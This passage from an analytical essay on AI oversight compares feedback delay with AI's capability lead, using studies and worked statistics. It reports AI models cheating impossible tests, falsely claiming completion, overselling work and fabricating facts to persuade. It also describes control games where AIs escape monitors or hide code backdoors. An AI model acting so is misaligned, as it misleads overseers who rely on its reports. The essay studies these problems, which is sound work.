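The comparison with strategy is imperfect. The shoppers waited minutes for the outcome, and they could not look at the specifications for themselves. A ministry can demand the figures behind an energy plan and hire an engineer to check them. The engineer would help with checking the cost of a reactor today, but much less with checking a forecast of the price of gas in 2045.

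### What training for persuasion does to accuracy

Political argument is closer to strategic advice than shopping is, because the listener has to weigh many claims and may never learn who was right. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked to AI models that tried to change their minds on political issues. In one method, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the AI drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

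On open-source models, this raised the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both effects are small. Accuracy dropped much more between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two, so this is weak evidence about training on approval in particular.

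Models persuaded people mainly by packing in factual claims that a reader could check, and lying doesn't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The models and instructions that produced the most factual claims also tended to produce a higher proportion of false ones. This is fairly good news for an overseer, because if errors are a by-product of volume, a ministry could check a plan's claims and strike out the false ones. But many of the claims that matter in a twenty-year plan are forecasts, which a fact-checker can't look up.

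More recently, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with an AI as the listener. Small models played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, and earned a substantial reward only for raising an AI juror's belief that the defendant should be convicted. Before training, one model raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10 per cent to 59 per cent on average. After 100 rounds of training, it raised it to 96 per cent. Over the same period, it went from making up about one fact per trial to more than six. The habit carried over to selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which the model had not practised.

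Honest methods such as logical argument also tended to go with larger shifts in the juror's belief. The reward didn't distinguish these methods from making things up, so training could favour whichever worked and was easiest to find. Training also made the models worse at recognising that claims they had made up were false, which is a reason to doubt that an AI adviser could reliably check its own work.

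Wei and colleagues reduced the problem by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading arguments. The penalty was practical because each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so a second AI could identify anything that wasn't on the list. The same penalty would be hard to apply to predictions about the electricity market, because nobody can write such a list for them.

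The evidence on which kinds of training make AI more persuasive is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from training models to imitate successful conversations, though the models' accuracy improved by 4.89 points. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, training on examples of persuasive text modestly increased the change in people's attitudes (by 0.30 standard deviations), and a further round based on preferences between replies added nothing. Models may not need special training to persuade people of falsehoods. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that they can do so when prompted to argue that a conspiracy theory is true.

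The experiments support the third premise when graders lack the facts and count against it when they have them. None of the experiments had experienced officials judge long-range plans, so extending the results from shopping and political opinions to national strategy is still a guess.

### Would people notice and correct the problem?

Institutions have always relied on imperfect measures, and they often notice when one goes wrong. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* makes this case with a story about the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet. The first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to common sense. According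 to the critique, people try a new tool on everything, soon find out where it fails and stop using it there.

But Dantzig could see at a glance that the menus were absurd. An AI trained on approval would soon learn not to suggest vinegar, and would offer a menu that a dietitian might have written. If that menu damaged people's health only after twenty years, they couldn't discover the mistake by reading it or eating the dinner.

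Another objection in the critique is to the focus on goals that are hard to measure rather than, say, subjects where data are scarce. A country's national income is easy to measure, but a few hundred yearly figures are far too few to train a large model on. This is a fair objection to the 2019 essay. Long-range strategy has both problems, because results are few and arrive late.

Noticing a bad measure may not be enough to get rid of it. Clarke (2020) gives the example, in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, of a police chief who realises that a crime-prediction algorithm is biased. Without the algorithm, reported crime would probably rise and the chief's career would suffer, so the chief keeps using it. Clarke also expects companies that profit from such systems to lobby against restrictions, and honest people to disagree about whether anything is wrong while the measured results look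 good. Society may also come to depend on the systems. Clarke's last obstacle is that AI systems might resist correction, and it is the only one that requires the AI to be very capable.

Human consultants also win work by impressing clients and are often gone before the results come in. Christiano concedes that in the short term the problem with AI would look much like corporate lobbying, or any other case in which people hired to serve someone else's interests serve their own. One difference is that an AI can be trained on tens of thousands of scored conversations, with a dozen drafts of every reply, which is far more practice than any consultant gets.

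It is less clear whether an AI would be harder to catch than a person. Clarke notes that people who tamper with the figures tend to get caught, as eventually happened with CompStat, the New York police's system for tracking crime, and suggests that AI may be harder to inspect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that researchers can examine an AI's workings more easily than a human brain's, so replacing one person with an AI needn't make an institution more opaque. Another commenter answered that it is still easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post. The editor's colleagues can ask for the reason. If AI advice proves no harder to grade than a consultant's, proponents of the slow-feedback view can no longer claim that AI makes matters worse, but officials will still be relying on advice they can't grade.

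Experience may also help buyers recognise bad advice, as it did for the shoppers as soon as they learned what they had bought. But there is some evidence that repeated dealings with an AI don't help people judge its next claim. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pooled four experiments in which an AI argued with people who disagreed with it. In the first trial, the AI won people over 82 per cent of the time when it was right and 60 per cent of the time when it was wrong. By the final trial the figures were 81 and 78 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The researchers ran this analysis after the fact and on fairly few cases, so the apparent decline in people's ability to tell right claims from wrong ones may not be real. But a ministry that commissions an energy plan once a decade would get much less practice than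 these participants did, and would probably have to commission the second plan before it knew how the first had turned out.

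## Why might oversight fail first where AI's lead is largest?

The capability-lead view concerns AIs that are better than their judges, while the slow-feedback argument applies even to an AI that is not. A club chess player who sees a grandmaster give up a queen may not know whether it was a blunder or the start of a winning attack. If the club player had to approve each of the grandmaster's moves, the approvals would be poor evidence that the moves were good, even though everyone would know the result of the game within a few hours.

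As an AI improves and its judges don't, the judges miss more of its errors and may also reject good work because it looks strange to them. AI improves faster in some fields than in others, so the judges' grades stop being useful first in the fields where AI is furthest ahead of them.

The argument assumes that judges in every field can cope with a lead of about the same size, which is doubtful because judging is sometimes much easier than doing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which can take an hour to solve and a moment to check. But checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. If mathematicians can cope with a much larger lead than planners can, oversight could fail in planning first even though AI is further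 ahead in mathematics.

This argument also assumes that judges can only inspect the work itself, when they can sometimes use the outcome too. For example, the club player can see who won the game even without being able to grade individual moves.

### Games between weak overseers and stronger AI

Engels and colleagues tested oversight across such gaps by setting language models against each other in games where one player, the Guard, tries to keep control and the other, the Houdini, tries to escape it. Most models played both parts and earned a separate rating for each. The ratings follow the Elo system from chess, in which a Guard rated G beats a Houdini rated H with probability

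1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

Equal ratings give an even chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to understand it, then rise steadily, and level off when there is nothing left to learn. For example, two perfect noughts-and-crosses players always draw, even if one is much cleverer at everything else. The models roughly followed this pattern in a counting game simple enough to have a known winning strategy. So in a field where there is little to master, a larger general lead eventually stops helping the AI.

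The four main games were more like oversight.

| Game | The overseer's task | As models became more able | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the secret killer among them | Both sides improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two AI systems arguing for opposite answers and picks one | Judges improved, debaters stayed level | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) |
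| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program that passes its ordinary tests | Both sides improved, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Monitors improved, escapers stayed roughly level | 9.4% |

The success rates are estimates from lines fitted to the results, and they allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. Suppose a game favours neither side at equal ability, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game. Direct oversight across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9 per cent of the time, and splitting the gap into two steps lowers that to 6 per cent. If the game instead favours the overseer by 400 points, direct oversight succeeds half the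 time, and two steps raise that to 58 per cent. Engels and colleagues used the best number of steps for each game, and the success rates were still low.

These low rates seem to support the capability-lead view, but the trends behind them are less clear. In Debate and Wargames, more able opponents were no harder to oversee, and the result depended mainly on the overseer's own ability. In Debate this is partly by design, because both debaters get stronger together. Extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked at all. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer. But these backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can spread across many files, and people could often spot them.

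The researchers can also identify who won the games, because they know who the killer is, which answer is correct and which input sets off the backdoor. In Wargames, the game closest to strategy, they needed a third AI, the Narrator, to decide after five simulated months whether the escape had succeeded. The score therefore depends on the Narrator's judgment of what is plausible, and a ministry reading an energy plan has to rely on the same kind of judgment. The researchers also instructed the Houdinis to work against their overseers, which ordinary AI systems might not do.

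The games mostly test inspection. In Backdoor Code, for example, a reviewer has to approve or reject the program before seeing what the secret input does. The results suggest that inspection often fails when the AI's lead is large, but they can't show what happens when overseers can reliably test the answer.

### Why AI pulls ahead where answers are quick to check

Wei's essay also offers a prediction about where AI's lead will be largest. His "verifier's rule", which he also calls a law, holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

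- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes seconds;
- a computer can check many at once;
- the check closely tracks real quality;
- it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

The sorting program does well on all of these, while the energy plan does badly on at least the first four. Wei's own example of a bad case is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test.

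Reinforcement learning takes many marked attempts, so a model can practise most on tasks that a program can mark. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains that if people have to mark each attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for. If a program can mark them, the main limit is computing power. Imitating human writing tends to bring a model towards human level, but practice with automatic marking can take it much further. For example, AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became far better than the best human players.

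Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar point in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He called verifiability the best predictor of what AI will learn to do well, and added that the AI must be able to start again and make many attempts. A ministry deciding how many reactors to build can't start again with a different number.

If the rule is right, AI will stay closer to human level in strategy than in mathematics or software, because the slow feedback that makes strategic advice hard to grade also makes it hard to train an AI far beyond its graders. On the capability-lead view, oversight would then fail later in strategy than in those fields.

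### Does ability carry over?

One reply is that an AI can use what it learns in one field in another. Toner gives several reasons to expect some of this. Even before developers trained models to reason at length, researchers had found that adding code to the training data improved performance on other problems that required logical thinking. Models trained heavily on mathematics and code also learned to notice mistakes and go back, and to break problems into parts, which would both help with an energy plan.

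Toner guessed that developers would find ways to automatically mark AI's work on only a small proportion of the tasks people want it to do. But she expected skill at those tasks to carry over enough that small, hand-made training sets would produce excellent results on a much wider range. She was unsure how small those sets could be, and noted that researchers have no good theory of when skill at one task will transfer to another.

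More recent evidence suggests that the transfer has limits. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. They accept that AI is improving quickly and expect that to continue. Their evidence for the gap includes an experiment on whether AI agents can do AI research.

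*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the main question, without the answer, from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The people who had written the papers then graded the agents' work. One task was to find a precise way of controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network.

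The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper. They scored 2 out of 6 on one task and 1 out of 6 on the other, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*. They ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and reviewed the literature reasonably well. But they settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to go back when a method didn't work, and reviewed their own work too leniently. They also left much of their time and computing unused.

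Two papers are a small sample, and some experts think tighter controls on the agents would have solved part of the problem. But a different test gave a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human paper the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gains.

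These results fit the capability-lead view's prediction that AI will stay closer to human level where answers are harder to check. They also suggest that good graders can still judge AI's work there for now, since the experts clearly rejected the agents' papers. But these graders had already worked on the same questions, and ordinary reviewers have less time and knowledge. When Sakana AI sent three papers by an earlier system, the AI Scientist, to reviewers at an academic meeting, one scored high enough for acceptance. An official judging an energy plan is probably more like an ordinary reviewer, and can't run an experiment to settle a disagreement. Scored forecasts will be a better guide than these results to how far AI's ability has carried over to strategy.

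### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematics offers a much harder test of the capability-lead view. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing formal proofs that a computer checks. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

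Nobody could check this proof by reading it. Ten days after the proof was released, Torres (2026) reported in *No. 036* that no one yet understood it and that mathematicians were organising a joint project to extract a version people could read. Oversight that relied only on reading the proof would have failed.

Instead, the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in a day. They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The table is based on the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

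| Question | Who or what answers it | Result for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem? | People | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Computers | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output |
| Does the code prove that exact statement? | Computers | Two independent tools found an exact match |
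| Is the proof valid? | Computers | Several independent checking programs accepted it |

The first answer was easy because the statement was already in Mathlib. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that Alpöge couldn't have worded it to suit the proof. Computers checked the proof itself quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

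A checking program can have bugs, and a capable AI might find and exploit one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief surge in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's core checker and others, because AI had become very good at finding them. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless told to. Still, he built a new checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound. The communities used con-leche on the Riemann proof, along with checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

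Outsiders may still need the developer's help to run the checks. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier, 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until he had compiled it, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a much larger machine.

### What mathematicians still have to read

The checks show that the code proves the statement in Lean, but they can't show that it is the statement mathematicians care about. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b and c and any n of 3 or more. But Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

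A false statement like this does little harm, because no valid proof of it can exist. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that every network of a certain kind is secure, and the AI defines that kind so narrowly that no such network exists. The proof would be valid, but it wouldn't show that any real network is secure.

Lean code already sometimes fails to match the paper it accompanies, even when no one is trying to deceive. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems with such code, Buzzard counted about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open problem since 1960, but its Lean code proved only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved the full conjecture, but a reader who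 saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have thought it did.

Checking a statement can be a large job. The company Axiom Math used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. According to Buzzard, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the key ones. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines beyond what is in Mathlib.

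AI's lead may still cause trouble in mathematics, especially if AI systems start to prove theorems about concepts they invented and no human expert has vetted. People would then have to inspect the definitions, which could be long and unfamiliar. Results without formal proofs can also contain ordinary mistakes. A sign error led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which had Lean code, and Bowkis and colleagues cite research in which models wrote convincing but false proofs.

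For theorems whose statements people understand, though, the Riemann proof is strong evidence against the capability-lead view. Mathematicians could tell that the AI's reasoning was right even though they could not follow it. If any step had been invalid, the checkers should have rejected the proof, however persuasive it looked.

### When an AI can get round the test

A programmer can check software by running it as well as reading it, but a test covers only what someone thought to test. Wei notes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works, but would have no idea whether it leaked passwords. An AI may also be able to pass a test without doing the job, as one did when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing two easy tests.

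Some developers look for this behaviour by giving models impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite two results of these tests from the companies' system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default. In 29 per cent of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task. The figures date from 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. The tests measured different things, so the figures don't show which model was more honest.

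The testers could catch the models without being better programmers than them, because the tasks had no honest solution and any apparent success had to be false. Ordinary users don't know in advance which tasks are impossible. Suppose a company gives an AI 1,000 tasks, 50 of them impossible, and the AI completes the other 950 properly. If it falsely reports success on 29 per cent of the impossible ones, the company receives about 965 reports of success, of which about 15 are false. A reviewer who checked reports at random would find a false one about once in every 65 checks.

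This example could occur even if the AI were not ahead of the reviewer, since a mediocre programmer can also claim to have finished. A lead makes the problem worse if the reviewer can't tell that a task was impossible, or if the AI produces work faster than anyone can check it. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but could become harder to catch as people give AI agents tasks that are harder to verify.

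In his Redwood Research essay on overselling, Ryan Greenblatt finds that models oversell their work especially when it is hard to check, and also when tasks are large and difficult. This fits poorly with the capability-lead view, because if a lead were the main cause, overselling should be worst on the routine programming that models do best. But difficult work is usually also slow to check, so his observations can't show which matters more.

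*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found the same behaviour in science. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers following up on research by scientists at US national laboratories, in fields from quantum computing to materials science. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions the scientists set, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. An overseer can find such contradictions by comparing a paper with the records, without being an expert in its field.

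Better record-keeping may therefore do more for oversight than closing the gap in expertise. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week project in which agents linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that had produced them. Their experiments were small enough that anyone could check the results by running the code. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Torres reports that in a blind comparison with recent human papers, raters scored the agents' studies higher on rigour and lower on novelty. The two projects used different agents and tasks, so the records may not explain the difference in honesty, but they did make false numbers much easier to find.

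A record of what an agent did can show that it ran the tests it claims to have run, but not that they were the right tests or that a design will still be easy to change in ten years. Reviewers have to judge those questions by inspecting the work themselves, which puts them at a serious disadvantage when the AI's lead over them is large.

### How much a lead matters on its own

When AI is far ahead of people in a field, they will probably lose the ability to judge its work by reading it, but oversight is much less likely to fail as a result. Training tends to produce the largest leads in fields with quick, reliable checks, and overseers can often use the same checks. For example, a company that trains an AI to write formal proofs needs a program that can check them, and an outside mathematician can run that program too.

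The capability-lead view is more convincing for work that the available checks don't fully cover, such as the security of a large program or a theorem with thousands of lines of new definitions. An AI can apply skills it learned on problems with clear answers, while its overseers have no clear answer to compare its work with. The same would be true of strategy if general ability carried over well enough for AI to pull far ahead of human planners. The officials with the energy plan could then neither follow the AI's reasoning nor wait for the result.

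## How do feedback delay and AI's lead combine?

An overseer can judge an AI's advice by reading it or by waiting to see what happens. AI's lead makes reading less useful, and feedback delay limits what the overseer can learn by waiting. We can partly calculate how far one method can make up for the other, starting with how many outcomes an overseer would need to see if they learned nothing from reading. The statistical formulas below are standard, but most of the numbers are invented for illustration.

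### How many outcomes it takes to compare two advisers

Suppose the energy ministry asks two AI advisers the same questions, such as whether the price of gas will pass a certain level next month. On that question, the first adviser gives a probability of 70 per cent and the second gives 50. If the price passes that level, the first adviser's Brier score is better by 0.16 (0.09 against 0.25). If it doesn't, the first adviser's score is worse by 0.24 (0.49 against 0.25). If the first adviser is in fact better by an average of 0.02 per question, that advantage is tiny compared with these swings, so the ministry will need a lot of questions to detect it.

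The number it needs is

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / d)²

where d is the true difference in average score and s is the spread (standard deviation) of the differences on single questions. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference between two equally good advisers to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a more general version for comparing two AI models on the same questions.

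With s = 0.2 and d = 0.02, the ministry needs (2.8 × 10)² = 784 outcomes. If the true difference is 0.01, it needs 3,136, because halving the difference quadruples the number of outcomes needed. A difference of 0.02 is not unusually small. In Tetlock's 25-year study, the average scores of proliferation experts and non-experts differed by 0.023.

The spread s depends mainly on how much the advisers disagree. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that s is at most about the typical gap between their forecasts. So if s = 0.2, the advisers' probabilities usually differ by about 20 percentage points or more.

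A ministry willing to take more risk can choose between advisers after fewer outcomes. With 100 outcomes, the better adviser will have the better average score about 84 per cent of the time, and with 400, about 98 per cent. MacKay gets the same odds when a forecaster who knows the true probabilities competes against one whose forecasts are ten points off. But with 400 outcomes, the better adviser's advantage will pass the formal test only about half the time. MacKay won a university football forecasting tournament in 2010 by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably lucky.

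A simulation in *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) gives similar numbers for a contest with many entrants. Even if the winner's forecasts had matched the true odds exactly, the winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95 per cent chance of coming first. The person who came third would have needed about 1,024. Making hundreds of forecasts would be a great burden for people, according to the study. An AI can make thousands in an afternoon, so an AI adviser is limited by the number of questions whose answers arrive in time.

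If the ministry marks answers only as right or wrong, it may need even more of them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that it takes 1,028 questions to distinguish a model that is right 65 per cent of the time from one that is right 60 per cent of the time, when their answers are modestly correlated. Several common calculators are easy to misread as giving half that number, and a study that small would miss the difference about half the time.

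### Twenty questions about the same winter

All these figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If the ministry asks 20 questions about next winter's gas market, one very cold January could decide most of them. An adviser who happened to expect the cold would then get most of them right because of one lucky guess.

Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of outcomes by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions about each event and r is the correlation between their results. With 20 questions per event, a correlation of 0.05 gives a factor of 1.95, so the ministry needs about 1,529 outcomes instead of 784. A correlation of 0.20 gives a factor of 4.8. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, correlations in practice mostly fall between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide.

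The effect can also be large in tests of AI. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the margin of error about three times as wide, so the test would need roughly nine times as many questions to be as precise as it first appeared.

Asking more questions about the same events eventually stops helping. The number of separate events has to exceed n × r, a check that *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives for medical trials and that also applies here. For the two advisers, n × r is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so the ministry needs at least 40 separate events.

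| Separate events available | Questions needed about each | Total outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 1 | 784 |
| 77 | 20 | 1,540 |
| 50 | 69 | 3,450 |
| 40 | 931 | 37,240 |
| 39 or fewer | No number is enough | – |

Hemming and colleagues describe a real trial with this problem. Researchers wanted to know whether support workers could raise breastfeeding rates in one English region from 40 to 50 per cent, but there were only 40 teams of midwives, 20 for each half of the trial. If mothers under the same team were as alike as the highest estimates suggested, the trial could not reliably detect a rise of less than 12 points, however many mothers took part.

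A national energy strategy is in a worse position. A country may go through only a few major energy shocks in a decade, and each one affects prices, demand and investment together. Even if the ministry wrote a thousand questions about them and waited ten years for the answers, it would not have 40 separate events.

### The adviser is replaced before the answers arrive

Waiting also helps only if the ministry is still using the model when the results come in. If it uses a model for six months, it can ask a few hundred one-month questions on the first day, score them a month later and rely on the result for the remaining five months. With five-month questions, it has only one month to use the result, and with five-year questions, it replaces the model before seeing any outcomes.

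Six months is a reasonable guess. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives Claude Opus 4.1 a date of August 2025 and a retirement date of August 2026. Of the retired models with a date in their names, the longest-lived lasted just over two years. Customers who want the best model may switch much sooner. The earliest possible retirement dates for three successive versions of Claude Fable are in June, September and November 2027. If each date is the same length of time after release, a customer who always moves to the newest version will use each of the first two for less than three months.

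The ministry can still keep the old model's forecasts and score them when the answers arrive, but it will be hard to tell how well those scores apply to the model it is using by then. Models from the same developer may share tendencies, such as overconfidence about prices, which the scores can reveal. Even small updates can change a model's behavior a lot, though. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped sharply between two versions released about seven months apart. Anthropic advises customers to test replacement models thoroughly on their own tasks well before the old model is retired.

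An old record quickly loses value as models change. Suppose each new version's average Brier score differs from the last one's by about 0.02, in an unpredictable direction. Then even a perfect record of the previous version leaves the ministry uncertain by 0.02 about the current one. The ministry could get the same precision from (0.2 / 0.02)² = 100 of the current version's own outcomes, so the old record is worth at most 100 outcomes. With a new model every six months, a five-year forecast comes due ten models later, when the old record is worth at most 100 / 10 = 10 outcomes.

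Systems that recommend products or articles face a similar problem. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that if the environment changes about as fast as feedback arrives, observations are out of date when they come in and learning from them is impossible. In the ministry's case, the adviser changes too. The researchers found a way round the problem when early signals keep the same relationship to the long-term result. Yearly demand figures might serve as such signals for part of the energy plan, if the ministry could be sure that the relationship would hold.

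Old records may be more useful for judging the people who read the advice. If the same officials approved or rejected each model's plans, the outcomes will eventually show which kinds of plan those officials could grade, and many of the officials will still be in their jobs after the model is replaced. But their skill may not carry over to a new model that makes different mistakes. Studies that rely on expert graders also go out of date. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests AI on decisions that European executives face, reports that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organisers lose access to the original graders.

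### Adding inspection to outcomes

Most overseers can both read the advice and look at some outcomes. The following model combines these two checks. It is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result.

The strength of the evidence from outcomes is the true difference between two advisers divided by the uncertainty in measuring it. With d = 0.02 and s = 0.2, the strength is 0.1 × √n, and its square is 0.01 × n. The overseer needs a total strength of 2.8, the sum of 1.96 and 0.84 in the earlier formula.

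Suppose that reading the advice has a strength of 4 when AI has no lead, as much as 1,600 outcomes would provide. Let the strength fall to 4 × e^(−L) when the lead is L, so that each extra unit of lead leaves about 37 per cent of what was there before. When two sources of evidence are independent, the squares of their strengths add up:

total strength² = (4 × e^(−L))² + 0.01 × n

Setting the total strength to 2.8 and solving for L gives the largest lead at which oversight still works:

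L = ½ × ln(16 / (7.84 − 0.01 × n))

| Outcomes available in time | Largest tolerable lead | Share of inspection strength left at that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.42 | 65% |
| 400 | 0.71 | 49% |
| 700 | 1.47 | 23% |
| 784 or more | No limit | None needed |

With no outcomes, the overseer can tolerate losing only 30 per cent of the original power of inspection, but with 784 outcomes the overseer doesn't need to understand the advice at all. A short record helps little. The first 100 outcomes raise the tolerable lead by only 0.07, while going from 400 to 700 raises it by 0.76. A record ten generations old is worth at most ten outcomes and raises the tolerable lead by less than 0.01.

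Both views of where oversight fails first are special cases of this model. If AI's lead is the same in every field, oversight fails first in the field with the fewest outcomes, as the slow-feedback view predicts. If every field has the same number of outcomes, oversight fails first where the lead is largest, as the capability-lead view predicts. In practice, fields differ in both AI's lead and the number of outcomes, and the lead also grows.

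### How fast the lead grows

Suppose AI starts level with its overseers in every field and then pulls ahead at a steady rate. Oversight of a field fails when AI's lead in that field reaches the largest tolerable value.

| Field | Outcomes in time | Tolerable lead | Growth of lead per year | Years until oversight fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow feedback, slow growth | 0 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| Slow feedback, faster growth | 0 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
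| Middling feedback | 400 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Fast feedback | 784 | No limit | Any | Never |

Feedback delay determines how large a lead overseers can tolerate, and the lead's growth rate determines when it reaches that limit. If AI pulls ahead in strategy at 0.1 a year, oversight of strategy lasts over two years longer than oversight of the middling field, even though the strategists never see an outcome. At 0.3 a year, oversight of strategy fails first. The order changes at about 0.25 a year, which is half the rate at which AI pulls ahead in the middling field.

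Which view is right therefore depends partly on how much more slowly AI pulls ahead in strategy than in fields with better feedback. The difference could be large, as Jason Wei's verifier's rule suggests, but it could be small if general ability carries over well from mathematics and software to strategy.

Advice may also be harder to judge by reading in some fields than in others from the start. For example, forecasts of border changes were harder to judge by inspection than forecasts of nuclear proliferation, even before AI made any. If reading the advice starts with a strength of 2.5 instead of 4 and no outcomes arrive, the total is below 2.8 even when AI has no lead. Oversight of that field then fails on the first day people rely on AI for it, as the more extreme version of the slow-feedback view predicts.

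AI's lead can grow when overseers get worse as well as when AI gets better. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people learn to check work by first doing its routine parts, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer people able to oversee AI later. Experts may speed this up by turning what they know into training data.

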